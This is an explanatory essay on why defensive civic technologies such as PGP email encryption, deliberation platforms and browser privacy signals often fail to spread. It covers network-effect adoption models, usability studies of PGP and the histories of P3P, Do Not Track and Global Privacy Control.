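# Why defensive civic technologies often fail to get adopted and how some succeed

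## What defensive civic technologies are and what adoption requires

Defensive civic technologies are tools that protect people from harm or help a public reason and decide together, and that mostly benefit people other than their makers. One example is end-to-end encryption, used by the messaging app Signal, which scrambles a message so that the sender and receiver can read it but the company carrying it cannot. Another is Polis (often written pol.is), a deliberation platform, which is software that gathers many people's views on an issue. Participants submit short statements and vote on one another's, and the program groups participants by how they voted and identifies statements with support across the groups. A third example is Content Credentials, a content provenance tool. These are signed records, attached to a photograph or video, of where the file came from and how it has changed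 since.

All of these exist and do roughly what their designers intended, but that doesn't guarantee adoption. A tool can work well and still have almost no users ten years later, while another of the same kind becomes so common that people use it without knowing its name.

### Where the word "defensive" comes from

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the blockchain Ethereum, popularised the idea of defensive technology in his November 2023 essay *My techno-optimism* (2023). Fortune (2023) reported that the essay was a reply to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who had called for renewed enthusiasm about technology and markets. Buterin shared much of that enthusiasm but argued that the direction of technology matters as well as its speed, and that the pursuit of profit alone will not lead it in the right direction. He called his alternative d/acc, where "acc" stands for acceleration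 and "d" can stand for defence, decentralisation, democracy or "differential". The essay argues that inventors should speed up technologies that make it easier to protect people than to attack them, as long as those technologies don't put a central authority in charge of the protection. Buterin's model is Switzerland, whose mountains help protect the country and so allow it to leave its cantons alone.

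Buterin divides digital defence by how easily reasonable people can agree on who the attacker is. Everyone can see that a thief breaking into an online wallet is the attacker, so tools against such attackers, including encryption, count as cyber defence. People disagree about which posts mislead, so tools for that problem, including provenance, count as "info-defense". Deliberation fits neither category very well, which is why this section's term includes "civic" as well as "defensive". Buterin conceded that critics could fairly complain of "shoehorning", since the deliberation tool Polis helps well-meaning people find agreement but does little to keep ill-meaning people out. In a follow-up, *d/acc* (2025), he reclassified it as "progressive" social technology, but noted that very similar ideas underlie tools built for hostile settings.

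The idea is much older than its name. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, traces it to the Mohists of China's Warring States period, who taught besieged cities how to defend themselves in the hope of making conquest impractical. Sandberg credits the modern version to a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, but Bostrom had already set it out in 2002, in *Existential Risks*. Bostrom argued there that bans on a commercially attractive technology tend to be evaded, but that people can influence the order in which technologies arrive. They should therefore slow the dangerous ones and speed up those that reduce the dangers of others. Bostrom's list of technologies worth speeding up included surveillance, because it makes rules easier to enforce. Buterin, however, regards surveillance by a central power as one of the main things to defend against, so two people can hold the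 same principle and want opposite things for encrypted messaging.

Later work made the categories finer. Sandberg distinguishes safety technologies, which modify the risky thing itself, from defensive technologies, which reduce the harm without changing its source, and substitutes, which deliver the same benefit with less risk. *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024) uses the same three categories and is addressed to research funders and regulators. This is mostly advice about what to build and in what order, which is a separate problem from getting people to use it. The money that followed Buterin's essay also went towards building. In a 2024 interview with Buterin, 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, announced a programme for defensive start-ups at the incubator Entrepreneur First, which would cover founders' living expenses for twelve weeks and give the incubator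 an option to invest $250,000.

### Defensive in whose hands?

Many tools can protect or threaten people, depending on who uses them. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that the balance between offense and defense in AI depends on how people develop, deploy and control it, because software that detects a network intruder can also help an intruder avoid detection. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) describes how a tool's use can change when it moves to a new setting. A system for finding vulnerable people after a disaster may later help police look for "suspicious" ones, and maps drawn for relief work may become useful for national security.

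*You Don't Understand the Offense-Defense Balance* goes further and argues that no technology has a built-in balance. The essay compares the cost of an attack with the cost of stopping it, and uses invented countries to show that this ratio depends on the particular opponents and aim. Invading a mountainous neighbour might cost three times what the neighbour spends on defence, while invading an exposed coastal one might cost half what it spends. Defences can even backfire, because if a country seals its borders against tanks, another enemy may no longer fear that a germ released inside those borders would spread back home.

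That argument concerns wars and pandemics, and a chat app is only loosely comparable to a border wall, but the central point still applies. Encryption protects both dissidents and extortionists, and Sandberg lists it among the technologies whose value remains unsettled or "deeply contested". It is sensible to define the class by what a tool is for and who mostly benefits, and to leave open whether wider use would be good in every case. The disagreement also affects adoption, because officials who see a tool as a weapon will try to stop it. The United States government tried to limit the spread of strong encryption in the 1990s and failed, largely because code is so easy to copy.

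### From invention to effect

It helps to separate five stages, because people say that a tool "exists", "has launched" or "is in use" almost interchangeably.

| Stage | What has happened | How a tool gets stuck here |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Someone has worked out a method | Nobody turns it into something others can run |
| Release | Anyone can get the working tool or specification | Nobody outside its makers' circle tries it |
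| Pilot | A limited group tries it, often with the makers' help | The grant runs out or its sponsor changes jobs |
| Uptake | The people it is for use it routinely | Use stays shallow, or lapses |
| Effect | Harm falls, or decisions get better | People use it and the problem continues |

Press releases usually announce that a technology has reached the second or third stage, but readers tend to assume it has reached the fourth. A Knight First Amendment Institute essay on AI as a "normal technology" emphasizes the gap between availability and use. It cites a survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024. Most used it rarely, and their use came to between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. Both figures describe the same people in the same month, so a headline could accurately report either one.

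A defensive technology can be adopted and still not work. The Knight essay gives the example of a program from the hospital-software company Epic that warns doctors of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors a flood of false alarms. One of the inputs during testing had been whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, a clue available only once somebody suspects the illness. Sandberg describes the coded locks that the United States began fitting to nuclear weapons in the 1960s to prevent unauthorised use. Officially, the locks were compulsory and had full institutional backing, but the military resented them, stalled for years, and may have set the codes to a row of zeros.

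Organisations also have to change how they work before a new tool helps them much. According to the Knight essay, factories gained little from electric motors for nearly forty years after Edison's first central power station, until owners redesigned buildings and jobs around them. A city council faces the same problem with a deliberation platform. Even if thousands of residents vote on statements, the exercise remains a pilot unless the council funds and staffs it and accepts a duty to act on the results.

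### Why nobody wants to go first

A network effect exists when a tool becomes more useful to each user as more people use it. Suppose an encrypted messenger's value to a person is 10 times the share of her contacts who use it, and the effort of switching, including installing it and persuading relatives to join, offsets 3 units of that value. If 10% of her contacts use it, its value to her is 1 and she doesn't switch. At 30%, its value is 3 and she breaks even. Nobody switches below that share, so even an excellent messenger can stay empty indefinitely, because it starts with no users. The 30% is its critical mass, the share above which more people join without being persuaded.

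The threshold falls if the messenger also has a stand-alone benefit, something it does for its first user before anyone else has it. If it stores her private notes safely, for example, and that is worth 1 to her, she needs only 2 more from her contacts, and the threshold drops to 20%. In general, the threshold is the switching cost minus the stand-alone benefit, divided by the value of having everyone use the messenger. A stand-alone benefit of 3 would reduce the threshold to zero.

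The maker of an app that everyone already has can also remove the adoption threshold by switching encryption on in an update. Nobody has to change apps, and all of a user's contacts get encryption on the same day. Buterin argues in *My techno-optimism* that software that warns people of online fraud ought to come with wallets or browsers "by default" instead of waiting for each user to install it. Adoption then depends on one company's motives rather than on how many people already use the technology.

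The example treats everyone as alike. Rohlfs (1974), in *A Theory of Interdependent Demand for a Communications Service*, let people differ. Rohlfs worked at Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the American telephone monopoly, and wanted to know how a company might launch a video-calling service. Schmalensee (2011), in *Jeffrey Rohlfs' 1974 Model of Facebook*, sets out the model. A person subscribes if *f* × *w* is at least *p*, where *f* is the fraction of the population already subscribing, *w* is what the service would be worth to that person with everyone on it, and *p* is the price. If the values of *w* spread evenly between 0 and 1, the fraction who want to subscribe is 1 − *p*/*f*. The service is at rest when that equals *f* itself, which happens at

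*f* = (1 ± √(1 − 4*p*)) / 2.

At a price of 0.16, the two solutions are 20% and 80%. Below 20%, subscribers leave, which makes the service worse for those who remain, until no one is left. Above 20%, the service grows unaided to 80% and stops. Oren and Smith (1981), in *Critical Mass and Tariff Structure in Electronic Communications Markets*, likewise calculate both the size a service needs to get started and the size it finally reaches. If the price in Rohlfs's example rises above 0.25, the service loses all its subscribers from any starting point, even though three quarters of people would pay more than 0.25 if everyone belonged. Having no subscribers is stable at any positive price, so getting a service started takes a deliberate effort, such as a free introductory period, which Rohlfs warned could be ruinously expensive.

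It also matters who the other users are. Rohlfs imagined two pairs of people, with each person wanting to talk only to the other member of their pair. At a low enough price, there are four stable outcomes: nobody subscribes, only the first pair does, only the second pair does, or everyone does. A newsroom or a family can therefore pass its own adoption threshold while almost nobody else in the country subscribes.

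*The Economics of Information Security*, a 2006 review by Anderson and Moore, found the same logic in the history of internet security. SSH, which lets people log in securely to a distant computer, and IPsec, which protects traffic between networks, both spread widely because a firm gained from using them internally, whatever other firms did. Similarly, companies first bought fax machines to connect their own offices. Secure replacements for the internet's address and routing systems also existed by 2006, but it was difficult to get anyone to adopt them. These few cases were chosen to illustrate a theory, so they show that the mechanism is real but not how often it decides the outcome.

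### When several parties must act in turn

Some tools work only if several organisations each do their part. A photograph's signature is useful to a viewer only if the camera or editing program adds it, the platform carrying the photograph keeps it, and the viewer's screen displays it. Suppose half of all files carry a signature, half of platforms keep it and half of screens display it. If these shares are independent, viewers see the signature on 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 of files, or 12.5%.

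Because the shares at the three steps multiply, raising camera makers' share from half to all only doubles the total, from 12.5% to 25%. For half of files to reach viewers with a visible signature, each step would have to reach about 79%. If any step is at zero, no files reach viewers with a visible signature, so camera makers considering the expense and platforms each have good reason to wait for the other to act first.

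Anderson and Moore illustrate a similar problem with a medieval city. If each family guards one stretch of the wall during a siege, the city's safety depends on the family that makes the least effort. If single combat decides the outcome, only the best knight matters, and in a war of attrition everyone's efforts add up. Adding participants helps when efforts add up but hurts when the outcome depends on the weakest participant. The chain of signatures does worse than the wall, since its 12.5% is well below each party's 50%.

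### Who pays when everyone benefits

Economists call something a public good, such as clean air, when one person's use leaves no less for others and people who have not paid cannot easily be excluded. Bostrom describes the reduction of catastrophic risk as a global public good, and Buterin uses the term for projects that are valuable to very large groups but have no obvious business model. Buterin adds in *d/acc* that this class of technology has its own difficulty, because a tool designed to avoid central points of control lacks the usual places to charge a fee.

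Users have the same weak incentive as makers. In 2000, when viruses typically used home computers to attack a company's website, the economist Hal Varian observed that a sensible person might spend $20 to protect his own hard disk but not to protect a stranger's site, according to Anderson and Moore. Early file-sharing networks faced a similar problem. Few people adopted academic designs such as Freenet, which had each user store and serve a random selection of other people's files. Gnutella and Kazaa attracted very many users, who had to share only what they had downloaded for themselves.

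Changing who pays for losses can change behaviour, sometimes more than the sums involved would suggest. American banks generally had to refund a disputed card payment unless they could show that the customer was cheating. British banks could mostly insist that their cash machines were secure and the customer was mistaken. The British banks spent more on security but suffered more fraud. Anderson and Moore attribute this to staff growing careless because they knew that nobody would take complaints seriously. In *d/acc*, Buterin similarly argues that legal liability could push organisations to adopt defences they would otherwise neglect.

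Sandberg points out that one funder is enough to get a useful tool built, even if every other funder turns it down. But no single actor can get the tool adopted, unless one company controls the default. Far more tools are therefore probably released than used.

### What the successes cannot show

People write about the tools that get used, and this distorts the lessons they draw. Suppose that ten of a hundred tools succeeded, and that the code was public for eight of the ten successes and 72 of the 90 failures. The share is 80% in both groups, so openness doesn't explain why some tools succeeded. But someone who studied only the ten successes would see that most were open and could conclude that openness was the reason. This error, called survivorship bias, is hard to avoid here because failed tools leave so little behind, perhaps only a dead link or a pilot report with no follow-up.

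Comparisons are more informative when the cases are similar in most respects. The file-sharing networks are a fair example, because they used broadly similar technology but differed markedly in what they required of users. Comparing a single tool before and after one change, such as a new default, can be even better. These comparisons can still mislead, because a tool that failed may have had no fault except too few initial users. In Rohlfs's model, at a price of 0.16, the same service offered to the same population ends up with 80% of people using it if a quarter use it at the start, and with no users if only a tenth do.

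## Encrypted email and the first explanations of why it stalled, 1991 to 2008

In 1991, the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), which adds end-to-end encryption to email. According to *Re: What's Up Johnny?* (2019), a study of attacks on encrypted email, PGP was prominent in the "crypto wars" of the mid-1990s, when the United States government tried to limit strong encryption, and activists and journalists still think highly of it. Very few other people adopted it. *27 Years and 81 Million Opportunities Later* (2022) covers 27 years of email at one large university, with 37,089 users and 81.6 million messages. Only 5.46% of the users ever used PGP or its main rival, S/MIME, and only 0.06% of the messages were encrypted. By 2018, Zimmermann was among the experts abandoning PGP, according to *SoK: Securing Email* (2018), a review of the field.

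By 2008, researchers had offered two explanations for why encrypted email stalled. Some argued that ordinary people couldn't operate the software, a problem that calls for better design. Others blamed incentives, because a person who adopted encrypted email before her contacts did gained almost nothing from it. Solving that problem would take mandates, subsidies or some other way of getting many people to start together.

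### How PGP works, step by step

PGP gives each user two mathematically linked keys. The public key can go to anyone, and the owner keeps the private key secret. Only the private key can decrypt a message that somebody has encrypted with the matching public key. Suppose Alice and Bob want to exchange private mail:

1. **Make a key pair.** Each of them installs PGP, generates two keys and chooses a pass phrase to guard the private one.
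2. **Publish the public key.** Each emails it to the other or posts it on a key server, a public directory of keys and names.
3. **Get and check the other person's key.** Anyone can post a key under Bob's name, so Alice needs some evidence that this one is his. She can ask him, or see whether people she trusts have vouched for the key by signing it.
4. **Encrypt.** Alice encrypts her message with Bob's public key, and Bob decrypts it with his private key.
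5. **Sign.** Alice signs the message with her own private key. Bob's copy of PGP uses her public key to confirm that she wrote it and that nobody has altered it.

Both must also back up their private keys, because anyone who loses a private key permanently loses the mail encrypted to it.

Even if Alice is the only one who cares about privacy, she cannot encrypt anything to Bob until he has completed the first two steps, and he may never have heard of PGP. She can sign all her mail without anyone's cooperation, but Bob cannot verify her signature until he has the software and her key.

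S/MIME, which dates from the late 1990s, works in much the same way and also requires both correspondents to have keys. It uses certificates from a central authority instead of relying on users to vouch for one another, and various mail programs support it without extra software.

### Novices in the laboratory

*Why Johnny Can't Encrypt* (Whitten and Tygar, 1999) reported the first formal test of whether ordinary people could follow these steps. Whitten and Tygar chose PGP 5.0 because its interface was good by the usual standards, with clear buttons and icons. The twelve participants were experienced email users aged 20 to 49, including programmers, a medical student and a writer. Before the test, none could explain the difference between public-key and private-key cryptography.

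Each participant played the coordinator of a political campaign and had 90 minutes to sign and encrypt a secret itinerary and email it to five colleagues, whose keys were already on the key server. The experimenter played the colleagues by email, answering questions and complaining when they couldn't read a message.

| Step | Participants who managed it |
|---|---|
| Publish their own public key | 10 of 12 |
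| Get the team's public keys | 8 of 12 |
| Encrypt with any key at all | 11 of 12 |
| Encrypt correctly for the team | 4 of 12 |
| Decrypt a reply | 4 of the 5 who received one |

Seven people encrypted the message with only their own public keys, so no one else could read it. This mistake is easy to make because a front door key both locks and unlocks the door. Three people sent the secret unencrypted, and one of them seemed to think the program had encrypted it automatically. Of the eight who obtained their colleagues' keys, three worried about whether to trust the keys, and none used the ratings PGP provides for that purpose.

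Whitten and Tygar concluded that security software needs a stricter standard of usability than other software. People want to send email, and security is at best a secondary goal, so they won't look for controls or read a 132-page manual. They also can't safely learn by trial and error, because nobody can be sure that a secret left unprotected for even a moment has stayed secret. Wheeler (1999), in *PGP User Interface work at CMU*, passed the findings on to developers of free PGP-compatible software the day after Whitten presented them.

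Newer versions of PGP helped less than one might expect. *Why Johnny Still Can't Encrypt* (Sheng, Broderick and colleagues, 2006) tested the main steps again in a pilot study of PGP 9, along with backing up keys. According to a summary in *Why Johnny Still, Still Can't Encrypt* (Ruoti, Andersen and colleagues, 2015), users still struggled to manage keys, and encryption had become so unobtrusive that they couldn't tell whether a message had been encrypted.

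Ruoti and colleagues then tested Mailvelope, a browser extension that adds PGP to webmail such as Gmail. Earlier studies had paired each novice with an experimenter who knew the system. They instead recruited ten pairs of friends, all students, and put the two friends in separate rooms. One had to send the other an encrypted social security number for a tax return, and the other had to reply with an encrypted confirmation code.

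One pair succeeded, after 45 minutes, and one of its members already knew about public-key cryptography. In two of the other pairs, the sender never worked out how to send any message with Mailvelope, and in another two, the recipient didn't know what the block of scrambled text was. Seven pairs made the old mistake of encrypting with the sender's own public key. One participant sent his friend his private key and its password, though both must stay secret for the encryption to protect his messages. Mailvelope's average usability score was 34.5 out of 100, in the bottom 15% of products rated on that scale. Yet it had 4.6 stars out of five from 242 users of Chrome's extension store, presumably because people who couldn't use it rarely reviewed it.

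*We're on the Same Page* (Ruoti, Andersen and colleagues, 2015) describes a companion experiment the group ran over the same two weeks. In it, 25 pairs of students did a similar tax task with Pwm, Virtru and Tutanota, three encrypted email tools that handle keys automatically. Each pair had 15 minutes per tool, and only one of the 75 attempts ran out of time.

A gap that wide is unlikely to be due to chance, and the students and task were much alike, so the Mailvelope users probably failed because they had to manage keys manually. But the easier tools gave weaker protection. Pwm and Virtru used a separate server that gave keys to anyone who could prove control of an email account, so a dishonest email provider could have read the messages. With Tutanota, users had to agree on a password, and 17 of the 25 pairs sent it in an ordinary email. The researchers had also built Pwm themselves. Some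 participants distrusted the easiest tools because they saw no sign of encryption.

### What willing volunteers can show

These experiments are strong evidence of a barrier to adoption. Participants in the 1999 and 2015 PGP tests had a reason to encrypt, at least half an hour to do it, and someone waiting for the message. Most of them still failed, so someone installing PGP alone would probably fare no better. One of the 2015 participants said, "After five minutes, I would have just given up and called."

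The experiments are much weaker evidence about how many people would adopt a version that worked, because they removed the other obstacles to adoption. Participants were told to encrypt, so the studies could not measure how often they would have chosen to. In 1999, all five colleagues had already published their keys. In 2015, the friend had agreed to come along and was waiting in another room with instructions to reply. Outside the laboratory, the hard part may be persuading a friend to install anything, or remembering that a message is worth encrypting.

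The samples were also small. With one success in ten pairs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%, so the results don't show that PGP became harder to use after 1999. The 2015 test was also harder, because two novices had to succeed instead of one. If a third of novices can manage PGP, and friends are no more alike in this ability than strangers, both people will succeed in only one pair in nine.

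### An explanation from incentives

In *Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols*, Ozment and Schechter (2006) instead assume that people can switch to a security technology instantly, and ask when anyone would want to.

In their model, adopting the technology costs user *i* a fixed amount *c*ᵢ and brings her a benefit *b*ᵢ(*A*), where *A* is the set of people using it, including her. The benefit never falls when others join. Nobody loses anything by waiting, so each person waits until her benefit would exceed her cost. The technology therefore spreads without help only if people can join in an order where each one gains as soon as she joins.

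To draw the curve, they assume that everyone is alike and that each new user adds less value than the one before. If *M* is the benefit when everybody has adopted, the benefit when a fraction *x* has adopted is

*B*(*x*) = ln(1 + (*e*ᴹ − 1)*x*).

Setting this equal to the cost *c* gives the tipping point, or critical mass:

*x* = (*e*ᶜ − 1) / (*e*ᴹ − 1).

With a maximum benefit of 5 and a cost of 3, the tipping point is about 13%. If the benefit grew in a straight line to the same maximum, the tipping point would be 60%. Ozment and Schechter based their curve on earlier work on the value of networks and did not measure it, so their model is more useful for explaining why a tipping point exists than for estimating where it lies for a real product.

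Signed email has an additional problem when few people sign. Suppose Bob checks signatures and receives an unsigned message that appears to be from Alice. It may be a forgery, or Alice may not sign her mail. If he accepts it, checking signatures has gained him little, but if he rejects all unsigned mail, he loses mail from nearly everyone he knows. Being strict is therefore most disruptive for the first adopters and becomes less so as more people sign.

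The paper lists six ways to get past the tipping point. They raise the benefit to early adopters, lower the cost of adoption, or get a whole group to adopt at once.

| Strategy | How it helps | Example in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Global mandate | Everyone who refuses pays a penalty | None that seemed workable on the internet |
| Partial mandate | Enough people must adopt to carry the rest | Card companies requiring online shops to encrypt web connections |
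| Bundling | The tool comes with something else people want | IPsec, which protects internet traffic, as part of the next version of the Internet Protocol |
| Adoption within one organisation | The organisation gains enough internally to go first | SSH, for logging in securely to distant computers |
| Coordination | Several organisations agree to start together | A technology consortium of financial firms |
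| Subsidy | Someone else pays part of the cost | Government money for free software to secure the internet's address directory |

These measures can fall short. In 2006, despite the card companies' rule, fewer than 300,000 websites had the necessary certificates, while 40 million .com names were registered.

Ozment and Schechter did not examine PGP, but the history of S/MIME fits their list well. Companies adopted it to protect their intellectual property and governments adopted it to comply with regulations, according to *SoK: Securing Email*. An employer can install the software for its whole staff and benefit from secure internal mail even if nobody outside uses it, whereas a private citizen can't install it for her friends.

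### What successful protocols had in common

The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, published a review of why some protocols (sets of rules that let computers communicate) spread and others don't. *What Makes for a Successful Protocol?* (Thaler and Aboba, 2008, RFC 5218) compared eight cases and counted a protocol as successful if it met its original goals and came into wide use. It advised waiting five to ten years before declaring a protocol a failure.

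Two factors mattered most in the early stages. The protocol had to meet a real need, so that its benefits exceeded its costs, preferably for each organisation that had to change something. It also had to be "incrementally deployable", meaning that early adopters gained something even if the rest of the internet changed nothing. Freely available code, an open specification and freedom from patents or fees came next, and could decide the outcome between otherwise similar rivals. Good technical design and an open process for maintaining the standard mattered little at first. The original security system for Wi-Fi spread despite a serious cryptographic flaw, because it was the only one available and each network's owner could switch it on independently.

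SSH met both main conditions, since an organisation could protect its administrators' passwords without waiting for anyone else. It also had a shortcut for checking keys. A user accepts a server's key on trust the first time she connects, and the program remembers it for later visits. Experts criticised this "leap of faith" because an attacker could exploit the first connection, but users liked it. PGP's users had to check each new correspondent's key themselves or accept a similar risk.

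Multicast between networks met neither condition. It was meant to let a broadcaster send a single stream across the internet, with routers copying it only where the paths to different viewers divided. Every router between the sender and each viewer had to support it. Network operators had to make the changes, but application makers got most of the benefit. Operators also often charged by bandwidth, which multicast was designed to save. It failed to spread even though its code and specification were open and free.

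PGP was not among the eight cases, but it looks more like multicast than like SSH. By 1999, it had a published standard and free implementations. But it didn't benefit someone whose correspondents hadn't adopted it, and it may not have met a pressing need for most people.

### Would a perfectly usable PGP have spread?

The two explanations are partly compatible, because difficulty is one of the costs in Ozment and Schechter's model. If better design cut the cost in the earlier example from 3 to 1, the tipping point would fall from 13% to about 1.2%, or from 60% to 20% in the straight-line version. In both versions, good design makes it much easier to reach critical mass, but someone still has to recruit the first users.

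The success of SSH is some evidence that design matters. In *Lessons from the Success of SSH*, Rosasco and Larochelle found that network effects had not been a significant obstacle. They concluded that SSH replaced telnet, an older and less secure program, because it offered the same functions and was easier to use. Ease of use may well be decisive when a tool's usefulness doesn't depend on other people adopting it.

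There are three reasons to doubt that better design would have been enough to get people to encrypt their email. First, of the 50 students who tried the automatic tools, 72% agreed that they wanted to be able to encrypt their email, but only 20% expected to do so frequently, and many couldn't say when they would need it. Ruoti and colleagues themselves questioned whether usability was the true obstacle. Stated intentions are weak evidence, but people usually overstate how much they will use a tool, particularly just after a demonstration.

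The university data offer a better test because some pairs of users had already overcome the network problem by installing S/MIME and exchanging certificates. On average, these pairs still encrypted only 3.36% of the emails between them, which counts against the idea that people were merely waiting for their contacts to join. The software may still have been part of the problem, since people who used several mail programs encrypted less, probably because each program needs its own copy of the keys. Signing was also far more common than encryption, at 2.8% of all messages against 0.06%. The incentive explanation would predict this, because a sender can sign without anyone's help, but a mail program that signs everything automatically would produce the same pattern.

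People may also dislike what encryption implies. For *Secrecy, flagging, and paranoia* (2006), Gaw, Felten and Fernandez-Kelly interviewed members of an organisation whose work required secrecy. Its technical staff set up encryption software for everyone, which removed much of the difficulty and gave each person colleagues to exchange encrypted email with. The members still regarded routine encryption as paranoid. An encrypted message looked urgent as well as confidential, so it was annoying to open one and find something mundane. Some members didn't intend to use the software regularly.

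A perfectly usable PGP would therefore probably have spread further among lawyers, activists and companies with regular secrets to send, and perhaps among their clients, but it probably wouldn't have become routine for the public. Most people had no strong reason to encrypt a given email, and those who did still needed a recipient who could decrypt it. Even with a better interface, encryption would also have taken away features people value, such as webmail search, which requires the provider to read stored messages.

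The answer is different if "perfectly usable" means that users do nothing. The mail program would have to create the keys, find everyone else's and encrypt by default. The companies that make mail programs would decide whether to encrypt email, as WhatsApp's owners later did for its messages, and they would need a reason to do the work and give up access to the mail.

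## Browser signals that ask websites not to track, 1997 to 2026

A privacy setting in a web browser avoids the two obstacles that held back encrypted email. A user has to tick one box at most, and the setting works whether or not her friends use it. But it needs the cooperation of the websites she visits, and many of them earn money from the tracking she wants to stop.

Much of this tracking relies on cookies, small files that a browser stores and later sends back to whoever set them. An advertising company whose code runs on thousands of unrelated sites can use a cookie to recognise the same browser on all of them. Since 1997, engineers have made three main attempts to let people refuse tracking automatically instead of site by site.

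| | P3P | Do Not Track | Global Privacy Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| What passes between browser and site | The site sends a coded privacy policy, and the browser compares it with the user's settings | The browser sends "DNT: 1" with every request | The browser sends "Sec-GPC: 1" with every request |
| What the site must do | Describe its practices truthfully | In California, state in its privacy policy how it responds | In at least five American states, stop selling or sharing the user's data |
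| What happens if it does nothing | Internet Explorer blocks some of its cookies | Nothing | Regulators can fine it |

### P3P, a privacy policy for software to read

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes many of the web's standards, began work on the Platform for Privacy Preferences, or P3P, in 1997 and published it in 2002. A participating site posted its privacy policy in a form that software could read. With each cookie, it could also send a "compact policy", a string of short codes for what data the site collected, why, who received it and how long the site kept it. TEL, for example, stood for telemarketing.

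Microsoft gave sites a strong reason to take part. At its default setting, Internet Explorer rejected third-party cookies (those set by a company other than the site the user was visiting) if they came without a compact policy, or if the policy's codes indicated that identifiable information was collected without giving people a choice. But the browser only looked for combinations of codes that Microsoft considered unsatisfactory. It didn't check that the codes existed or that the policy was complete, so it accepted cookies whose policy was a meaningless string.

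*Token Attempt* (Leon, Cranor and colleagues, 2010) examined P3P compact policies from 33,139 websites and found errors in 11,176 of them (34%). The software could detect only invalid, missing or contradictory codes, so it would have missed false claims made with valid, consistent codes. Internet Explorer's default filter still accepted cookies from 98% of the sites with faulty policies. Amazon's entire policy was "AMZN", which isn't a P3P code, and Facebook's in 2009 was "HONK".

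Some of these errors were typing mistakes, and six domains, some hosting many small sites, accounted for about 40% of the faulty policies. The error rate falls to 24% when counted by domain. Copied policies are harder to excuse. Microsoft's support site recommended an invalid policy, CAO PSA OUR, to fix a problem with cookies, and 2,756 of the sites used it. Another 4,360 used a policy from a technical blog whose author promised that it would get a cookie past any privacy setting. That policy contained no detectable errors, so it isn't included in the 34%. When Leon and colleagues checked 30 of the sites using it, they found ordinary written privacy policies at only 15, none of which properly matched the codes.

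Internet Explorer therefore penalised sites that posted no policy but not sites that posted a meaningless one. Regulators could have closed that gap. In 2002, officials from several countries had agreed that a P3P policy was legally binding, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, could act against deceptive privacy policies. But by 2010 the FTC had not brought a case over a machine-readable policy. The W3C declared P3P obsolete in 2018.

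### Do Not Track, a request without a duty

In July 2009, the researchers Christopher Soghoian and Sid Stamm built a Firefox add-on that sent an opt-out request to every site. Stamm (2011) called it a proof of concept. The eventual signal was one line in the header, the technical information a browser sends with each request for a page, image or script. Earlier opt-outs had relied on cookies, so users who cleared their cookies also deleted their opt-outs. Clearing cookies doesn't remove a header signal, as EFF, a digital-rights group, explains. The US Federal Trade Commission endorsed the idea in 2010 and suggested it as an alternative to regulation.

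Mozilla, which makes Firefox, identified a "chicken and egg problem" in January 2011. Sites had no reason to recognise a Do Not Track header that browsers didn't send, and browser makers had little reason to send one that sites ignored. Mozilla proposed to start sending the header before sites recognised it. In March, the Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *Do Not Track, Meet IETF* (2011) announced a draft standard, written with Stamm, that covered both the header and how sites had to respond to it. Safari and Firefox added a Do Not Track setting that year, and every major browser eventually had one, according to *SoK: Advances and Open Problems in Web Tracking*, a 2025 review.

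Getting websites to respond was much harder. In September 2011, the W3C set up a working group of browser makers, advertising companies and privacy advocates, who had to agree on what "tracking" meant. Many advertisers were willing to stop targeting ads by browsing history, but they wanted to keep collecting data for purposes such as market research and measuring audiences. Privacy advocates replied that someone who asks not to be tracked expects the collection itself to stop. The group also argued over companies such as Facebook, which people visit directly but whose buttons appear on other companies' pages. It took years to settle on a definition, which nobody was obliged to use. The group defined tracking as collecting data about a person's activity across different contexts, and keeping, using or sharing that data outside the context it came from.

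In February 2012, the Digital Advertising Alliance, which represents the main American advertising trade groups, promised at the White House to honour the Do Not Track signal when users had chosen it. Microsoft made agreement harder in May by announcing that Internet Explorer 10 would send the signal by default. In October, the Alliance told its members that they could ignore the signal from Internet Explorer 10. Roy Fielding, an editor of the draft standard, wrote a change to Apache, widely used web server software, that made it discard the browser's signal.

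The advertisers reasonably argued that a setting a user has never touched is weak evidence of what she wants, but they also had a financial motive. Suppose a site loses 40% of the advertising income it earns from each visitor whose signal it honours. If 5% of visitors send the signal, the site loses 2% of its total advertising income. If a popular browser's default raises that share to 50%, it loses 20%. A default can help an encrypted messenger spread, but the Do Not Track default made the signal more expensive to honour for companies that were free to ignore it.

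The Alliance left the working group in 2013. Microsoft stopped turning the signal on by default in 2015, but the advertisers didn't return. The W3C closed the group in January 2019, citing too little deployment. Apple removed the setting from Safari that year because trackers could use it to help tell browsers apart, and Mozilla removed it from Firefox in 2025. In *An Overview of the History, Laws, and Technology Behind Opt-out Preference Signals*, Zimmeck, Goldberg and colleagues (2026) told California's privacy regulator that Chrome still has the setting. They also quoted the one duty that lawmakers attached to the signal, a California rule requiring sites that track people to disclose how they respond to it, which a site can satisfy by disclosing that it doesn't respond.

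### Global Privacy Control, almost the same signal with a law behind it

In 2020, the privacy researchers Ashkan Soltani and Sebastian Zimmeck proposed Global Privacy Control (GPC). Their partners included The New York Times, Mozilla and the privacy-focused browser company Brave, according to *Technical Report: The Need for a (Research) Sandstorm through the Privacy Sandbox* (2025). A browser with GPC switched on adds one line to each request and gives the same signal to any script on the page that checks for it. Do Not Track could also do both. In W3C TAG's *WG New Spec* (2026), the record of a review by the consortium's technical advisers, a reviewer asks how the two differ in function, and a colleague answers that GPC has a law directly attached to it.

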